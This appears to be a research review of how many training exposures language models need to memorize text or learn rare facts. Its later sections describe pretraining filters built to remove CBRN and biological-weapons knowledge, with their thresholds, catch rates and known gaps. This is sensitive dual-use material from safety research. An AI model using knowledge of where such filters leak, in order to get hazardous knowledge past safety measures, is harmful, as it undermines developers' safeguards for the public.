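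Later measurements show that models memorize more than tests for exact recitation detect, but they do not clearly show that one exposure is enough. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a model produces a passage exactly or with a few tokens changed. In one example, Llama 1, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Counting two slightly altered versions as well raised the chance to 35.8%. A test for an exact match that checked only the model's most likely output would have recorded a failure, because that output was one of the altered versions.

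In a sample of Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could produce 2.57% of sequences nearly word for word, compared with 1.42% exactly. They counted a sequence if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, which is a much lower bar than reciting it on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues' measure can understate near-exact recall because it stops at the first token that differs. A model that changed one word after 12 tokens and then continued correctly would still score 12. But the Wikipedia figures do not separate text with one copy from text with many, and other websites often copy Wikipedia.

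One result appears to contradict Huang and colleagues directly. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested GPT-Neo, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,000 passages from a public benchmark. The training data contains only one exact copy of each passage. The model's top-ranked answer was the exact 50-token continuation for 39% to 51% of the passages, depending on how the researchers sampled the outputs.

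These passages cannot be typical. GPT-Neo and Pythia were trained on versions of the same text collection, yet the much larger 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could continue only about 0.9% of randomly chosen sequences for 32 tokens or more. The two tests differ in their prompts and sampling, but that is unlikely to explain a more than fortyfold gap. The benchmark probably contains many passages that are easy to recite because near-copies exist or their format is predictable. Confirming this would require training a similar model without those passages. Until then, the result is compatible with some memorization from one copy but does not demonstrate that it occurred.

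Larger and newer models also mostly recite text that appears many times in their training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked the outputs of three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, against their complete training data. When the models were given no prompt or only one common word, they often reproduced training text, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

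Barmina and colleagues also gave the models the openings of randomly chosen training documents. Only 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. With everyday sentences as prompts, the figure was at most 0.03%. The longest stretch an output shared with the training data still averaged 13 to 18 tokens with those prompts. Short matches are therefore common in ordinary output when it is compared with an entire training collection. A 12-token match with one particular passage, as in Huang and colleagues' test, is less likely to happen by chance.

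Nik Khah looked for weaker traces than recitation. He compared a model's loss on sentences from novels with its loss on controls, most of which were the same kind of sentence with one word changed. He then calculated how often the real sentence had the lower loss in a random pairing, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Exact copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
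| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| About 1,200 (median for twelve famous lines) | 0.83 |

The first three scores were flat within the margin of error as the number of copies increased, though they should have risen if exposure were driving them. The gap between a sentence and its altered version was also about the same whether the original had one copy or a hundred. Most of the advantage seems to come from the novelists' choice of words, to which models assign a higher probability than to a substitute.

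To control for differences between sentences, Nik Khah also compared how well Pythia and OLMo 2 predicted the same sentence when it was more common in one model's data than in the other's. Additional copies made a sentence slightly easier to predict, but they explained less than 1% of the variation. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a few exposures leave little trace. It seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues, who could identify texts with 64 copies almost perfectly, but they had inserted those texts themselves and knew the number of copies. Nik Khah's counts miss an unknown number of variants of each sentence, which would blur any relationship between copies and predictability.

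The training method can also change how strongly a model memorizes. In *Memory Dial* (2026), Zhang and Emami altered the usual loss to put more pressure on a model to be confident about its training text. As they increased this pressure, the models also got better at predicting sequences that occurred only once. A rule about how many copies of a text a model needs to memorize it may therefore hold only for a particular training method.

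But a model can get better at predicting a text and still be very unlikely to recite it. At a high setting, the continuations of rare sequences had a negative log-likelihood of 29.7, compared with 27.2 for frequent ones. If these figures are totals in natural logarithms, the model would produce the typical continuation of a rare sequence about once in 8 trillion attempts.

### Recitation and knowledge

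A model can memorize and recite a text without learning the connections it would need to use the information. GPT-2 reproduced long stretches of source code, but almost never the notices identifying who had written it. It also joined two unrelated pieces of memorized text and named the wrong person in a real murder case. Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost the gains they had made by memorizing a mathematics test when the numbers in the problems changed.

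A model can apparently also learn facts that are repeated in varied wording, and a search for copied passages would miss this knowledge. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model answered a quarter of the questions about four fictional texts after training on thousands of paraphrases of each, and no single wording appeared often enough to explain those answers as recitation.

Recall also requires much less text. "Ilse Varnholt" is only a few tokens long, so a model could learn the name of Harrowmere's architect without being able to recite a sentence about the bridge. Huang and colleagues' 12-token limit does not rule this out. They also warn that tests of exact wording may miss some of what a model has memorized, because it can store text in a more abstract form. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model could sometimes continue a memorized passage correctly even after they replaced a word in the prompt with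 a synonym.

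## How many documents it takes to recall a rare fact

A model needs fewer documents to answer a question about a fact than to recite the page that states it, but one may still not be enough. Researchers have used two methods to estimate how many it needs. Some count the documents that mention a real fact in a model's training data and compare the count with the model's answers. This works for large models and ordinary text, but it shows only a correlation. Others insert invented facts into the training data a known number of times. This can show cause and effect, but researchers have so far done it only with fairly small models.

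### Counting documents about real facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. It tested models from 2022 and earlier, so its accuracy figures are out of date, but later researchers still build on its method.

The researchers first ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text. This program tagged the people, places and things named in each document and matched them to entries in a public database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" counted as the same man. For each question, the researchers then chose one entity from the question and one from the answer, and counted the documents that named both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

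The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when around 10 documents named both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the same relationship held when documents were removed, deleting nine out of ten documents about a fact would lower accuracy by only about 10 points.

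To check whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder, the researchers looked at how well people answered the same kind of question. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their scores show that rare facts are easy to find in a text, not that they are easy to remember.

Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web collection. They sampled 100 questions at each level of document count, deleted every document that named both entities, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents, so those documents had probably taught the first model the answers. On questions with few documents, the two models scored about the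 same, because the first had rarely answered them correctly. With only 100 questions per level, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of one or two points.

### Why the counts can overstate exposure

A document that names Dante and Florence may not say where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant but not enough. If these shares also hold for rare facts, a fact with a count of ten is stated in about three documents, and a fact with a count of one is usually not stated in the counted document.

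Other errors make the counts too low. An entity linker can miss a document that refers to Dante only as "the poet", and a page that states a fact five times counts once. The BLOOM counts cover only English text, although the models also trained on other languages.

The researchers also dropped every question with a count of zero because they assumed the linker had made a mistake. Without those questions, there is no way to subtract the answers that a model guessed or inferred.

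*LMEnt* provides more accurate counts of the English Wikipedia passages that mention each entity. It combines Wikipedia's hyperlinks with an entity linker and a program that works out what words such as "he" and "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages retrieved for an entity did mention it. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted a model's accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one alone or the number of visits to the Wikipedia page. A passage can still mention both without stating the fact that connects them.

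The researchers then tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps during its training on this text. From one test to the next, the model learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in 1 to 10 passages, and forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times. The count alone therefore does not determine whether a model knows a fact at a given point in training. Some of these changes are probably luck, though, because the researchers counted a fact as learned after one correct answer, and some questions, such as those about a person's religion, have few plausible answers.

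### Inserting invented facts

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* avoided the counting problem by inserting 2,048 invented facts into pretraining data. One was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents, such as forum replies and advertisements, that stated or implied it in different words. The researchers tested 360-million-parameter models with separately written four-option questions.

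In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%, increasing roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. It climbed quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Because each fact had at most 300 documents, a model with 1,000 exposures to a fact must have trained on many of its documents several times.

The model learned much faster than the counts from natural text suggest. The researchers think overcounting may explain the difference, since a natural document can name an entity without stating the fact. The test was also easier, because the model only had to pick one of four answers, whereas BLOOM had to write its own.

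The short training run also helped. It used 7.2 billion tokens, so 20 exposures were only about 360 million tokens apart on average. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, they would be 750 billion tokens apart, and if Chang and colleagues are right about a learnability threshold, much of the gain from each exposure might fade before the next.

A second set of invented facts, about people with common first and last names, shows why a baseline matters. Accuracy was already 60% without any exposures to the facts, and it levelled off at around 87%. The researchers suspect that information about real people with the same names influenced the answers, or that the generated questions were flawed. Anyone who tested only the finished model would have mistaken most of the 87% for learning from the invented facts.

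The language of a document also affects how much it helps a model recall a fact. In a model trained on English and Arabic, a document in one language improved answers in the other by on average 0.9% as much as a document in the same language as the answer. By that estimate, it would take about 110 Arabic documents to improve an English answer as much as one English document. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. The invented names shared no tokens across the two scripts, which made the connection especially hard to learn.

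### Whether any curve reaches one document

None of these studies measures how well a model recalls a fact in new words after training on one document. Two earlier experiments included single exposures but tested something else.

| Study | Facts | Lowest exposure above zero | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Real facts in web text | 1 to 10 documents, grouped together | Written answers |
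| *LMEnt* | Real facts in Wikipedia | 1 to 10 passages, grouped together | Completing a sentence |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | Invented facts | 20 exposures in the main experiments | Four-option questions in new words |
| Wei and colleagues | Inserted test questions | 1 exposure | The same questions |
| Chang and colleagues | Invented passages | 1 exposure | Probability of the answer only |

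Extending a logarithmic curve downwards does not solve the problem. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the curve needs some adjustment near its start, and the result for one exposure depends on that adjustment. For example, three simple curves fit the English results of 34% with no exposures and 96% with 1,000:

- If accuracy starts at 34% for one exposure and rises with log n, where n is the number of exposures, the first exposure adds nothing.
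- If accuracy rises with log(n + 1), the first exposure adds about 6 percentage points.
- If accuracy approaches its limit exponentially and makes 90% of its gain by 300 exposures, the first exposure adds about half a point.

Detecting a half-point gain would take a large experiment. In the main experiments of *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, each combination of exposures had 128 facts with five questions each. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of at least five points.

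### Why wording matters as well as repetition

The variety of exposures matters as well as their number. In experiments with synthetic data, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model must train on a fact in enough different forms before it can use the fact in new contexts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports that five rewordings were enough in those experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models memorized facts almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures.

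Seeing a fact worded in different ways may help a model recall it because of how the model is trained. A model that repeatedly trains on "The architect of Harrowmere's stone bridge was Ilse Varnholt" can lower its loss by connecting "Ilse" to that exact string of words. That shortcut does not help it predict another page that says "Varnholt drew up the plans for the crossing at Harrowmere". The model can predict both pages better if it connects the person, the town and the bridge in a way that does not depend on one sentence.

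*Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that repetition without rewording can work very badly. They collected 12,290 one-sentence facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column and trained six existing models on each sentence 1,000 times. None of the models then answered more than 1.5% of direct questions about the facts correctly. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 1.9% before this training and 1.5% after it.

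One of the facts is that Kanye West's first version of the chorus of "Gold Digger" took a woman's point of view. The question describes the chorus and asks for the song's name. In the training sentence, the name comes before the point of view, so the model was never trained to predict the name from that detail. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall that B is A.

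Llama 3.1's score rose to 16% when Zhang and colleagues changed the training task, hiding different parts of each sentence and training the model to fill them in. The sentences contained no new information, but the model had to predict each part from the text after it as well as the text before it.

These results seem to conflict with the 96% accuracy that followed 1,000 exposures to facts like the one about Arqous. That experiment used hundreds of wordings, mixed the facts with ordinary text, and tested recall with four-option questions. Zhang and colleagues trained on the new facts alone, which damaged the models. Llama 2's score on questions about older knowledge fell from 51% to 26%. The near-zero scores may therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability, and do not show that a model would learn equally little from repeated sentences during pretraining.

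### What fine-tuning on small collections shows

Even in fine-tuning, where each document has far more influence than in pretraining, models often learn little from plain text. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2024, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport that covered events after its original training data ended. After 40 passes, the model answered 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

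To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned hundreds of models on facts in different formats, keeping the amount of text and information about the same. Encyclopedia-style articles were among the least effective formats, and question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective. Models trained on the pairs did better than models trained on the articles even at filling in blanks in encyclopedia articles. The researchers did not find a full explanation for this.

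Models learned numbers less reliably than other details, though their wrong answers were usually about the right size. For example, one model's answer for the number of people who had donated to a campaign was 912, when the correct number was 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models often failed to use a new fact in multi-step reasoning, even when they could state it if asked directly. The researchers kept only reasoning questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt included the necessary information, so the questions themselves were not too hard. A model that can name Ilse Varnholt may still not consider Varnholt's other bridges when it plans repairs to this one.

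Other researchers have improved recall by adding many rewordings of each document. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 117 recent news articles. Training on the articles alone improved accuracy modestly, and accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of rewordings from 1 to 40 per article. They comment that a model ought to need only one or two variations, not 20, to learn a small piece of information.

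Most of the benefit of the rewordings probably came from their varied wording rather than from any facts they added to the articles. Simple paraphrases written by Llama 2 itself worked about as well as paraphrases from GPT-4o, a more capable model whose training data may have already covered the events.

These results make it less likely that a model would learn to answer questions from one plain article seen once in pretraining, but they do not rule it out, because fine-tuning differs from pretraining in more than the number of exposures. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. Pretraining also mixes each document with many other kinds of text, including questions and answers about other subjects. Zhao and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found that including questions and answers about some people in pretraining helped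 a model answer questions about other people.

### What changes in larger models

Kandpal and colleagues found that larger BLOOM models answered more questions about rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They extended this line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialized system, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The largest BLOOM model has fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, so both figures are too far beyond the data to be useful forecasts.

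More recent work covers much larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

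P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in the scores. It also implies that a model needs about twice as many parameters to reach the same score on a topic that is ten times rarer.

The largest open model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the rounded numbers in their formula give about 33 trillion.

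Even when a topic has only 32 works, a paper's title and authors can appear in many documents, because other papers repeat them whenever they cite it. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations. The 405-billion-parameter version recalled less prominent papers, with a median of 806 citations. Both models may also be able to recall more obscure papers than the ones they listed, since the prompt asked for only ten.

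In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested facts that a model cannot easily work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. He sorted 1,400 questions into seven levels of difficulty and tested 93 models whose parameters are public. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's overall score. The gain was 30 points at the fourth level, but only 8 at the sixth and 2 at the seventh.

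Larger models may still learn the rarest facts. Li assigned the questions to levels by checking which of six reference models could answer them, so the hardest levels are mostly questions that most of those models got wrong. Some commercial models also did much better on these questions than the public ones. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth-level questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5%. Li's results fit a series of S-shaped curves, in which accuracy on very rare facts stays low until models reach a certain size and then rises quickly.

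A test of immediate answers can also miss knowledge that a model has stored. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before answering, its score on the sixth level rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Some of the additional correct answers may be better guesses, but reasoning may also have helped the model recall facts it could not produce without it.

Newer models did not recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found an improvement of 0.13 points a month after accounting for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence against the idea that better training methods are steadily reducing the number of documents it takes for a model to recall a rare fact. However, newer models may decline to answer more often, which would lower their scores even if they could recall just as much.

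The comparisons by Smith and colleagues and by Li cannot show whether larger models learn more from each document, because larger models often train on more text as well, which may contain more mentions of a rare fact. Comparing models trained on the same data avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. The larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts. In *LMEnt*, increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but made little difference for rarer ones.

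Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, which is more direct evidence that size itself helps. If that advantage continues to grow with size, a model with trillions of parameters could need far fewer documents than the small models in the insertion experiments. How many fewer is unknown, because none of these researchers trained a model of that size on facts inserted a controlled number of times.

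## How filters remove dangerous text before training

Nobody knows how few documents a very large model needs to learn something, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model has to remove nearly every document about it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered a web collection of about 410 million documents. That is too many for people to read, and checking them all with a large language model would be expensive. The researchers therefore ran a quick keyword screen on every document and a slower classifier only on those it flagged.

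### A document filter step by step

The filter needed examples of the target domain, so O'Brien and colleagues used research papers that Li and colleagues had collected alongside WMDP: 24,453 on the topics of its biology questions and 66,360 on general biology.

1. To build the word screen, the researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.3, list specialized terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then discard terms unrelated to biological risk. They kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms.
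2. A program searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, 91.6% of the web collection, went straight into the training data.
3. A small model called ModernBERT-Large gave each flagged document a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to belong to the target domain. It scored long documents in pieces, and a single high score led to the removal of the whole document.
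4. The researchers filled the gaps with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.
5. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers.

A classifier trained only on research papers might not recognize the same knowledge in a forum post. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. They also had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web documents to use as further examples.

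Their strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word screen flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first training stage and 9.4% in the second. Their weak filter did the same in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, where it deleted only 5.0%.

### What the filtered models knew

The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. The two WMDP columns are the stricter versions of the biology test described earlier, and guessing gives 25% on both.

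| First stage | Second stage | WMDP, 868 questions | WMDP, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word screen | Word screen (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word screen | Screen and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Screen and classifier | Screen and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
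| Screen and classifier | Word screen | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The weak filter cut the unfiltered model's lead over guessing by half on the multiple-choice questions, and by 84% when the test scored each answer separately. Part of the remaining lead may come from clues in the answer options. The model trained on the weakly filtered text still scored 57% on the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded because other models could guess the answers.

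The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice biology questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with biology research content. Both models improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores varied widely between training runs. Without LAMBADA, the average is 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% for the weakly filtered model and 58.3% for the strongly filtered model.

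O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the second stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised WMDP scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

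Filtering may work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. In earlier research, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small set of documents but can pick up a hostile tone or a willingness to comply almost anywhere.

### Catch rate and precision

Two numbers describe how accurately a filter sorts documents:

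catch rate = target documents removed / all target documents

precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

The test set had about 30,300 documents, of which about 10,800 belonged to the target domain. The word screen caught 98.2% of the target documents, and 44.0% of the documents it flagged were in the target domain. At those rates, it flags about 24,100 documents, 10,600 correctly and 13,500 by mistake, and misses about 190 target documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish these figures for the classifier.

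These rates may not hold for the real training data. The word screen had already flagged every web document in the test set, so the catch rate does not account for dangerous web pages that lack the listed terms. This selection also made precision look worse, because every harmless web document in the test counted as a false alarm. Without the web documents, precision was 58.3%.

Precision also depends on how common the target domain is. Documents from that domain made up more than a third of the test set but are rare on the web. The word screen flagged 8.4% of the web collection. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to remove only documents scoring above 0.5, it removed 0.94% of the collection. If the classifier was roughly right at that setting, only about one in nine of the documents flagged by the word screen belonged to the target domain.

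A developer can catch more of the target documents by lowering the score at which the classifier removes a document, but the filter then also removes more harmless ones. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues set this threshold at 0.0105, so the filter kept only documents that looked almost certainly harmless to the classifier. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have cut the share of documents removed in the second stage from 5.0% to 2.0%, but more target documents could have passed the filter.

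Because the threshold was low, the classifier removed a lot of harmless text. Examples include an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The classifier may have misjudged the translations because it was trained only on English text.

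The small effect on general tests surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who conclude in their summary that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But tests of common sense and school subjects would not reveal every loss. A model could do well on them and still know unusually little about, for example, the economic history of the pandemic.

### What filtering costs

Building and running the full filter took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. About half of that went to rewriting papers to train the classifier, which a developer would not need to repeat for every model. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the model's training computation.

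The increase in computer time was higher, at 18%. The filtering run used 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. A small classifier may use such processors less efficiently than a large training run does.

Neither figure includes the human work that went into the labelled papers. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP questions and datasets. A developer filtering a new subject would need similar examples, which would be harder to collect for truly dangerous material.

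### Anthropic's experiment

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often abbreviated as CBRN. They compared several classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the two measures of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

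O'Brien and colleagues' word screen scored 0.61 on its test set, where a perfect filter would score 1. Chen and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.96. It was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from a written description of harmful content. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so Chen and colleagues used the small model there and tried Sonnet as a second step.

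The second step made the filter worse. The model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the harmful-knowledge test than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that their classifier test was misleading, because Claude had written all the documents in it as answers to exam questions, and real web pages look different. A high F1 score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work in training.

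The small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction because a model that knows nothing would still get 25% by guessing:

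- Lead over guessing without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- Lead over guessing with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- Share of the lead removed: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

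By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter achieved a 50% reduction on their multiple-choice questions. The models, questions and thresholds all differed, so this does not prove that their filter was better. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also scored so close to chance that filtering could remove little measurable knowledge.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Document filters have trouble with short passages in otherwise harmless text. Suppose a 2,000-token guide to Harrowmere's cafés includes one 15-token sentence about who designed the bridge. A developer who wants to keep that fact out of a model must either delete the whole guide or leave the sentence in.

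Rathi and Radford found that such mixtures are common. In the educational web pages they used for training, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, about 40% contained a little medical text, and about 37% were more than one-tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Removing them therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text, yet left scattered medical passages in most of the remaining documents. Some of these passages were probably not medical, since the classifier that identified medical tokens also made mistakes.

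To train a classifier for single tokens, Rathi and Radford needed text with every token labelled. They labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 600 medical features in an existing model, Gemma 2. If a token strongly activated at least two of these, they labelled it medical, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can mean an illness or a computer program. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

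Researchers tried two ways of filtering the tokens that a classifier flagged. For example, in the sentence "The café stands by the bridge, which Ilse Varnholt designed, and opens at nine", the classifier might flag "which Ilse Varnholt designed".

- With masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but the training program leaves the flagged tokens out of the loss. The model gets no direct training in predicting "Varnholt", although it can use the name as context when it predicts "and opens at nine".
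- With removal, the training program also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. The model never reads the name, but the sentence has a gap in it.

Masking keeps the text coherent but may let the model learn something about the flagged words, because those words can help it predict the ones that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves broken sentences.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered data, on data with whole documents removed, and on data with tokens masked or removed. For 521-million-parameter models, they varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. When the two methods produced the same loss on medical text, token filtering damaged the models' predictions of biology papers less than document filtering did.

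### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To compare filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated the compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on the target domain

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

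These slowdowns look dramatic partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown means the filtered model's loss is about 17% higher than that of an unfiltered model with the same compute, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means it is about 50% higher.

The larger figure also seems to depend on an extrapolation. When developers increase parameters and training data together, as Rathi and Radford did, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model they compared had 61 million. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, though the advantage over document filtering is clear.

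Other tests gave similar results. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than before in biology, and about the same as before in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were far less accurate, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering affected the written answers less.

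Both kinds of filtering slowed learning of the filtered subject more in larger models. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models will still learn the subject from text the filter misses. But the largest model was small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models that can learn from very few examples.

Filtering also had to begin early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. What a model learns from that unfiltered text probably lasts much longer than a single fact, because the text includes a huge number of medical documents that repeat and support one another. This may explain why early filtering mattered even though Chang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found that models forget texts they saw early in training.

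### What developers disclose about their own models

Several companies report filtering the training data of their released models. OpenAI used classifiers to remove CBRN material and other harmful content, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It treated filtering as an extra layer of protection and argued that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" about CBRN by reusing the filters from GPT-4o, with a particular focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

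Halving the amount of text is much less effective than removing a subject. If the relationship Kandpal and colleagues found between the number of documents and accuracy held here, halving the documents would lower accuracy on factual questions by only about 3 points.

Google reports "considerable safety filtering" of the data for its open-weight Gemma 3 models in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), but does not say how much text it removed. When O'Brien and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version, it still answered 61% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 53% for their own unfiltered model. Google may have aimed its filters at other kinds of content.

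More recent documents are also vague. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods used to clean and filter the training data, which could refer to quality control as easily as safety. Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.1 clearly has hazardous knowledge. Anthropic judges that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and limits direct access to vetted users. Chen and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic has used their filter for any released model.

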